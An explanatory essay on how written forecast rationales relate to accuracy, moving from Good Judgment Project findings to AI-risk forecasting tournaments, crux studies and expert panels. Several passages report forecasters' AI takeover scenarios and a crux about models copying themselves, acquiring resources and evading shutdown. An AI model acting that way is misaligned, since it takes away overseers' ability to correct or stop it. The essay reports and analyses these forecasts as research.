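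Raters favored most of the features associated with accurate forecasts, such as facts and attention to timing, but gave them the wrong weights. With other features held constant, extreme confidence was the strongest sign of an inaccurate forecast, yet it barely affected the ratings. Raters also disagreed a good deal, and two people's ratings of the same rationales correlated at only .33 on average.

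The comparison with the markers isn't quite fair, however, because GPT-4o saw both the text and the probability, while the raters saw only the text. They couldn't notice a mismatch between the two, which is one of the most informative things to look for. The .07 is a fair estimate of what experienced forecasters got from a rationale with its probability hidden, and a reader who sees both might do better.

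Human readers also look like better judges in the 2025 data. Those raters judged how much a rationale helped them update their own forecast, and their ratings did slightly better than the composite for single forecasts, .19 to .16. They could also tell good forecasts from very good ones, which the composite could hardly do. Asking what helped may work better than asking how well someone followed a checklist, but the forecasters, topics and format were all different, so it's hard to be sure. Raters still preferred longer rationales, with a correlation of .53 between rating and length.

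### Whether better rationales cause better forecasts

Careful people may write good rationales and make good forecasts without the writing improving the forecasts. In a relevant experiment in its fourth year, the Good Judgment Project told some forecasters that it would judge them on how well their rationales followed the checklist, instead of on their accuracy.

In the analysis by Karvetski and colleagues, judging forecasters on their rationales lengthened the rationales more than training or teamwork did, but improved accuracy less. It added about 21 words to each rationale and 0.04 standard deviations of accuracy, compared with 16 words and 0.09 for training and 9 words and 0.18 for working in a team. In the raw averages for that year, trained people judged only on their rationales did no better than trained people without that incentive, whether they worked alone (0.00 against 0.01) or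 in teams (0.18 against 0.21).

Training also seems to change how people write more easily than how well they forecast. The project assigned training at random, so the 2026 paper could compare 214 trained newcomers with 199 untrained ones. The trained group used more statistical reasoning and more facts, as the course had taught them to, but its accuracy over three seasons was practically the same (−0.12 against −0.13). The sample was small, however, and the larger analysis did find a benefit from training.

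Teamwork had the largest effect of the three. Team members had to justify their forecasts to each other, but they also saw each other's numbers and shared news, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of exchanging reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its Team Dynamics experiment to study how group size and information sharing affect accuracy. The 2025 rationales came from this experiment, in which 3,143 people first forecast alone, then rated other people's rationales and updated their forecasts. When Karvetski and colleagues published in June 2026, the institute had released only the experiment's plan and had yet to publish a paper on the results.

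There is a little evidence from AI systems. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025), language models reviewed each other's forecasts on 202 questions before updating their own. Accuracy improved by about 4% in one of four set-ups, where different models worked from the same information. One improvement of that size in four attempts is weak evidence.

Exchanging reasons may also lead forecasters to make the same mistakes. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analyzed 1,894 forecasters and found that pairs of teammates, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams, after adjusting for the difficulty of each question and the accuracy of each person. People who had only received the same training shared no extra errors. Teams may not have been assigned at random, so the shared information may not be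 the cause, but the result is a reason to give agreement between teammates less weight than agreement between strangers.

The researchers did not test whether decomposition helps. It appeared in fewer than 1% of the project's rationales, so they dropped that marker before the analysis, along with those for assessing a source's reliability and for testing how sensitive a result is to its assumptions. Several practices that make a long published rationale useful to readers are therefore untested as signs of accuracy. The researchers also caution that forecasters may leave out reasons they find hard to put into words.

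### What should change a reader's trust

Readers should start with the forecaster's record on similar questions, if there is one. The rationale is mainly useful for catching bad forecasts. A writer, human or AI, can easily produce any of the signs below on purpose, so they are weaker evidence when the writer knows that readers are looking for them.

Trust should go down when:

- the text and the number don't match, for example when the author calls a coup "quite unlikely" and forecasts 60%
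- the author says flatly that something will happen, without explaining what rules out the alternative
- all the evidence points one way, or a single cause explains everything
- most of the sentences are too general for anyone to check
- the author never mentions how much time is left or what happened in similar cases

A reader can trust a forecast a little more when the author gives a comparison class with its actual count, uses the deadline in the argument, and cites facts that turn out to be correct when the reader checks one or two of them. A good forecasting record should raise trust more than any of these.

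The length of a rationale shouldn't affect how readers judge a forecast, and neither should a claim to have "considered base rates" if the rationale doesn't give one. When a rationale breaks the question into parts, readers should judge that breakdown by the numbers in it, since nobody has shown that forecasters who break questions down are more accurate.

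## What rationales show in forecasts of AI progress and AI risk

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction by 2100 in time to help the people who have to act on it. A forecaster's record also helps less than usual, because most of the evidence about forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolved within two years. Readers therefore have to rely mostly on the forecaster's reasons. Research on rationales gives them little help in judging those reasons, because the Explanation Quality Markers were also tested on short-range questions.

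### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute collected a large set of rationales in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. It invited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), published by the institute, describes both groups as having distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future. Participants worked in teams, and each team wrote a shared rationale summarising its members' main arguments on both sides. The institute gave prizes for good rationales. It couldn't reward accuracy on questions about the years after 2030, so it rewarded participants for predicting the other participants' answers, a method called reciprocal scoring.

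The median AI expert put a 3% chance on AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

The question defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and many of the arguments for a low probability were about that threshold. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand in uncontacted tribes, and that AI would have little reason to hunt them down. Other teams doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can fully replace human labour, or noted that AI enthusiasts had a record of predicting it too early.

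Forecasters who gave higher estimates of AI risk pointed to how fast AI was improving. They described ways AI could kill huge numbers of people, such as an engineered pathogen or a nuclear war that began with military use of AI. They expected institutions to hand AI control of critical systems because AI would be so much more efficient. They also feared that developers would get only a few attempts at making a very capable system safe.

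A survey after the tournament gives a rough idea of how much of the gap came from disagreement about when AGI would arrive. Among respondents, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% when the institute told them to assume AGI by 2070, and the experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times afterwards, so most of the disagreement was about something other than timing.

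The organisers reported that few people had changed their minds, even though they paid participants for persuading others. One superforecaster blamed the format, saying that it spread the discussion over 59 questions and that the discussion reached diminishing returns after a couple of weeks. Others complained that teammates had stopped commenting or had never read the arguments properly. The institute's next project was partly a test of these explanations.

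### Forecasts with little reasoning attached

Samotsvety published its own AI forecasts in September 2022, while the tournament was still running. In aggregate, eleven forecasters gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's) by 2100 if no other catastrophe came first. A takeover wouldn't necessarily kill everyone, so this isn't directly comparable with the tournament's figures. The individual forecasts ranged from 3% to 91.5%. Before joining the group, five of the eleven hadn't been deeply involved in effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk very seriously. Their aggregate forecast was 14%.

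Eli Lifland, who compiled the forecasts, explained that the forecasters hadn't had time to write rationales, and linked to the reasoning behind his own estimate of 35%. Samotsvety's nuclear forecast, six months earlier, had given enough detail for a critic to find the step on which they and Samotsvety disagreed. Readers of the AI forecasts can't tell whether the forecaster who gave 3% doubted that powerful AI would arrive or expected it to be harmless.

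The post discloses that most of the forecasters had read a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and that the group had discussed it section by section. The report splits the risk from power-seeking AI into a chain of conditional steps. The tournament's background material also cited Carlsmith, and one participant estimated that about an eighth of their group had copied the chain and filled in their own numbers. Agreement between forecasts that share a source is weaker evidence, as with the two advisers who had read the same report.

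The Swift Centre produced forecasts for Google DeepMind of when AI models would reach certain dangerous capabilities. These were published with slightly more reasoning, which gave themes but no complete arguments. Readers can learn what the forecasters thought about, but not which arguments led to early or late dates.

### Looking for cruxes

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a much more intensive attempt to find out why people disagree. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Participants debated online and in about 35 moderated video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view before looking for cruxes.

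The participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They and the organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, and four into questions that people spent about an hour on.

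A good crux has to be uncertain, and its answer has to matter. The researchers combined both requirements in a measure called value of information. It starts from a standard formula for the uncertainty in a probability p:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. Suppose a crux has probability c, and the forecast would move to p₁ if the answer is yes and p₀ if it is no. The value of information is then the uncertainty that the answer is expected to remove:

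H(p) − c·H(p₁) − (1 − c)·H(p₀)

Dividing this by H(p) gives the share of the person's uncertainty that the crux would remove. For example, someone might put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. If a yes would raise their catastrophe forecast to 28% and a no would lower it to 15.7%, the crux removes about 2% of their uncertainty. The concerned group's better questions removed about as much.

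For the median sceptic, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would raise their median for extinction to at least 5% by 2030. For the median concerned participant, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers (people who work on giving AI the goals its developers intend) would say their estimate had halved. Each side would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds, mainly, Rosenberg and colleagues think, because such a change would signal surprising new evidence. US economic growth of 4% a year wouldn't have changed the median person's estimate on either side.

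A question can be informative to both sides without bringing them closer, so the researchers separately measured how much each question would narrow the gap between them. The best one was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and would have raised their risk forecast tenfold, to 1%, if it happened. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance. For a typical pair, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. They didn't ask how people would react if several cruxes came true at once, so it is unknown how much of the disagreement the cruxes could explain together.

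After eight weeks, the sceptics' median forecast had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. The arguments had even less effect than these changes suggest, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Both groups could list the other side's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason they disagree. The difficulty of killing everyone explains only a little of the disagreement. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity, the sceptics' median rose to 1%, but the concerned group's was 32%.

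Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). But the median year in which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned and 2450 for the sceptics. Their forecasts of severe harm from AI within the next thousand years were fairly close, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned.

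The two groups' disagreement rested on different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group began from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. These are rival comparison classes, and after eight weeks of discussion neither side could show that its own was the right one. The researchers chose the 22 participants because they disagreed strongly, so we can't infer from them how the wider field would respond to such a debate.

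### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks more questions that will resolve within a few years. Participants in its first three surveys wrote 1.7 million words. Of these, 339 experts wrote about 460,000, and superforecasters and members of the public wrote the rest. Experts averaged 92 words per rationale. About half of the superforecasters' rationales were longer than 100 words, compared with a quarter of the experts'.

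Murphy and colleagues used these texts to summarize qualitatively the mechanisms behind forecasts of fast and slow progress. Their summary describes what people believed but, unlike the scoring of rationales in the Good Judgment Project's data, doesn't test which reasons were associated with accuracy.

Some forecasters expect slow change because they believe new AI abilities take years to spread. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives an example from Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP paper. His median forecast for the share of US ride-hailing trips that driverless cars would provide in 2027 was 2.2%, compared with the experts' 7.3%.

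Mayland first checked the definitions and how the institute had calculated its starting figure, 0.27% at the end of 2024. He then looked at how other technologies had spread and settled on a doubling every year. Three doublings of 0.27% give 2.2%, and three more give 17.3%, his median for 2030. Finally, he imagined that his forecast had turned out wrong, perhaps because Tesla had suddenly turned many existing cars into driverless taxis, or because an accident had led to stricter rules.

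The model is simple enough that readers can change its assumptions. For example, one year without growth would halve the 2030 figure to 8.6%. Readers can also work out that the experts' numbers imply tripling every year for three years, from 0.27% to 7.3%. Yet the experts' median for 2030 was only 20%, close to Mayland's, so the two forecasts differ mainly on when the fast growth will happen. Mayland guessed that the experts gave too little weight to manufacturing and city-by-city regulation.

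Mayland was more optimistic than others on another question. He gave a 40% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2030, about twice the median among both experts and superforecasters. The biggest influence on his forecast was a remark by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one. Mayland pointed out that people who hadn't seen the remark would approach the question very differently. A written rationale makes such a gap easy to close, because other forecasters can then learn of the remark.

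He gave only 2% for 2027, because the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before it recognises a solution. To count, a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025. Even recognition after two years would have been quick, since the institute took seven years to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, one of the prize problems.

Later waves show that forecasters can reach similar numbers for opposite reasons. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute's summary of the fourth wave, reports that the median expert expected the leading AI companies' value per employee to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by 2030. Some forecasters attributed high valuations to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise revenue without more staff. A reader who saw only the median wouldn't know that a market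 crash would support the first group's reasoning and count against the second's.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the eighth wave was the first to repeat a question from the first wave. In the ninth, the institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median forecast was 70% among superforecasters and 62% among experts. Superforecasters were less worried than experts in the 2022 tournament, but their reasons then were largely about how hard it is to kill everyone, which don't apply to an event of this size.

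### A dispute over a summary

With so much text, most readers will only see a summary. In February 2026 the institute published one for the fifth wave, which included a question about when AI would beat a 2024 superforecaster baseline on ForecastBench, the institute's test of AI forecasting. The institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group" because their median date was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public.

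Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that the rationales showed some superforecasters expecting an early AI win because of how the test worked. Many questions were about weather, sports or financial data, where AI has an advantage, and the institute tested so many systems that one might pass by luck.

The complaint is partly right. Someone who expects AI to pass a test because the test is flawed isn't optimistic about AI. But the summary did mention that people disputed the milestone's significance, and left out only their reasons. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in playing down AI's progress, and it chose its own quotations without reporting how many superforecasters shared those views. A count of how many rationales included each objection would have resolved most of this dispute.

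### Comparing the reasons with events

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (September 2025) shows that both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
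| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' more accurate AI forecasts may reflect general optimism about technology rather than a better understanding of AI. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change.

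The study scored only the probabilities, but its results also bear on some of the rationales. Several teams had given low probabilities, arguing that AI researchers tend to predict progress too early. On these four questions, even the experts predicted it too late. The results provide much less evidence about whether AGI needs a new breakthrough, and none about whether AI could kill people in remote places.

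Forecasters kept underestimating AI after the tournament. In LEAP's fourth wave, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post noted that 33% was five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. AI had therefore improved less than it appeared from the score, but the forecast was still far too low.

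None of this settles who is right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risk. The adversarial collaboration suggests this is partly because progress in many AI abilities wasn't a crux. The median sceptic there gave a 70% chance to a milestone in AI coding and would have kept their risk forecast at 0.12% whether or not it happened. So a sceptic can be badly wrong about benchmarks and still have no reason, on their own view, to worry more.

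### Whether such probabilities can guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't rely on these probabilities at all. They write that a forecaster can justify a probability from past cases or from a reliable theory, but that neither exists for extinction by AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, and nobody can check whether that judgment is good on events this rare.

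They illustrate the last point with two imaginary forecasters. Both know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a forecast below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million risk. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the two differ on only about 1% of questions, and by less than a percentage point. Telling them apart by Brier score would take about a trillion forecasts. A good track record therefore can't rule out that someone's 1% forecast should have been one in a million.

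Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to publish their evidence and methods so that officials can decide whether the justification is good enough. They praise the 2022 tournament for doing so, but its rationales didn't persuade them. They found mostly speculation, such as a scenario in which AI cools the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipes out humanity. Publishing the rationales made the lack of evidence easier to see.

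Rationales can help with policy even when the probability is in doubt. Both sides of the adversarial collaboration would have learned something from tests for dangerous abilities, which is an argument for running them whoever is right. Some sceptics also found their own low forecasts alarming. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance.

Narayanan and Kapoor would resist that last step. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk can seem to justify stopping AI development, so the policy again depends on a number that nobody can defend. They prefer measures that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. A reader replied that policies should also work if the risk is high, and that people who think the risk can't be estimated shouldn't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of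 proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a political principle, and a better rationale for a forecast of 0.12% or 20% wouldn't settle whether to accept it.

Their objection doesn't apply to forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record. Narayanan later became a co-author of the LEAP paper.
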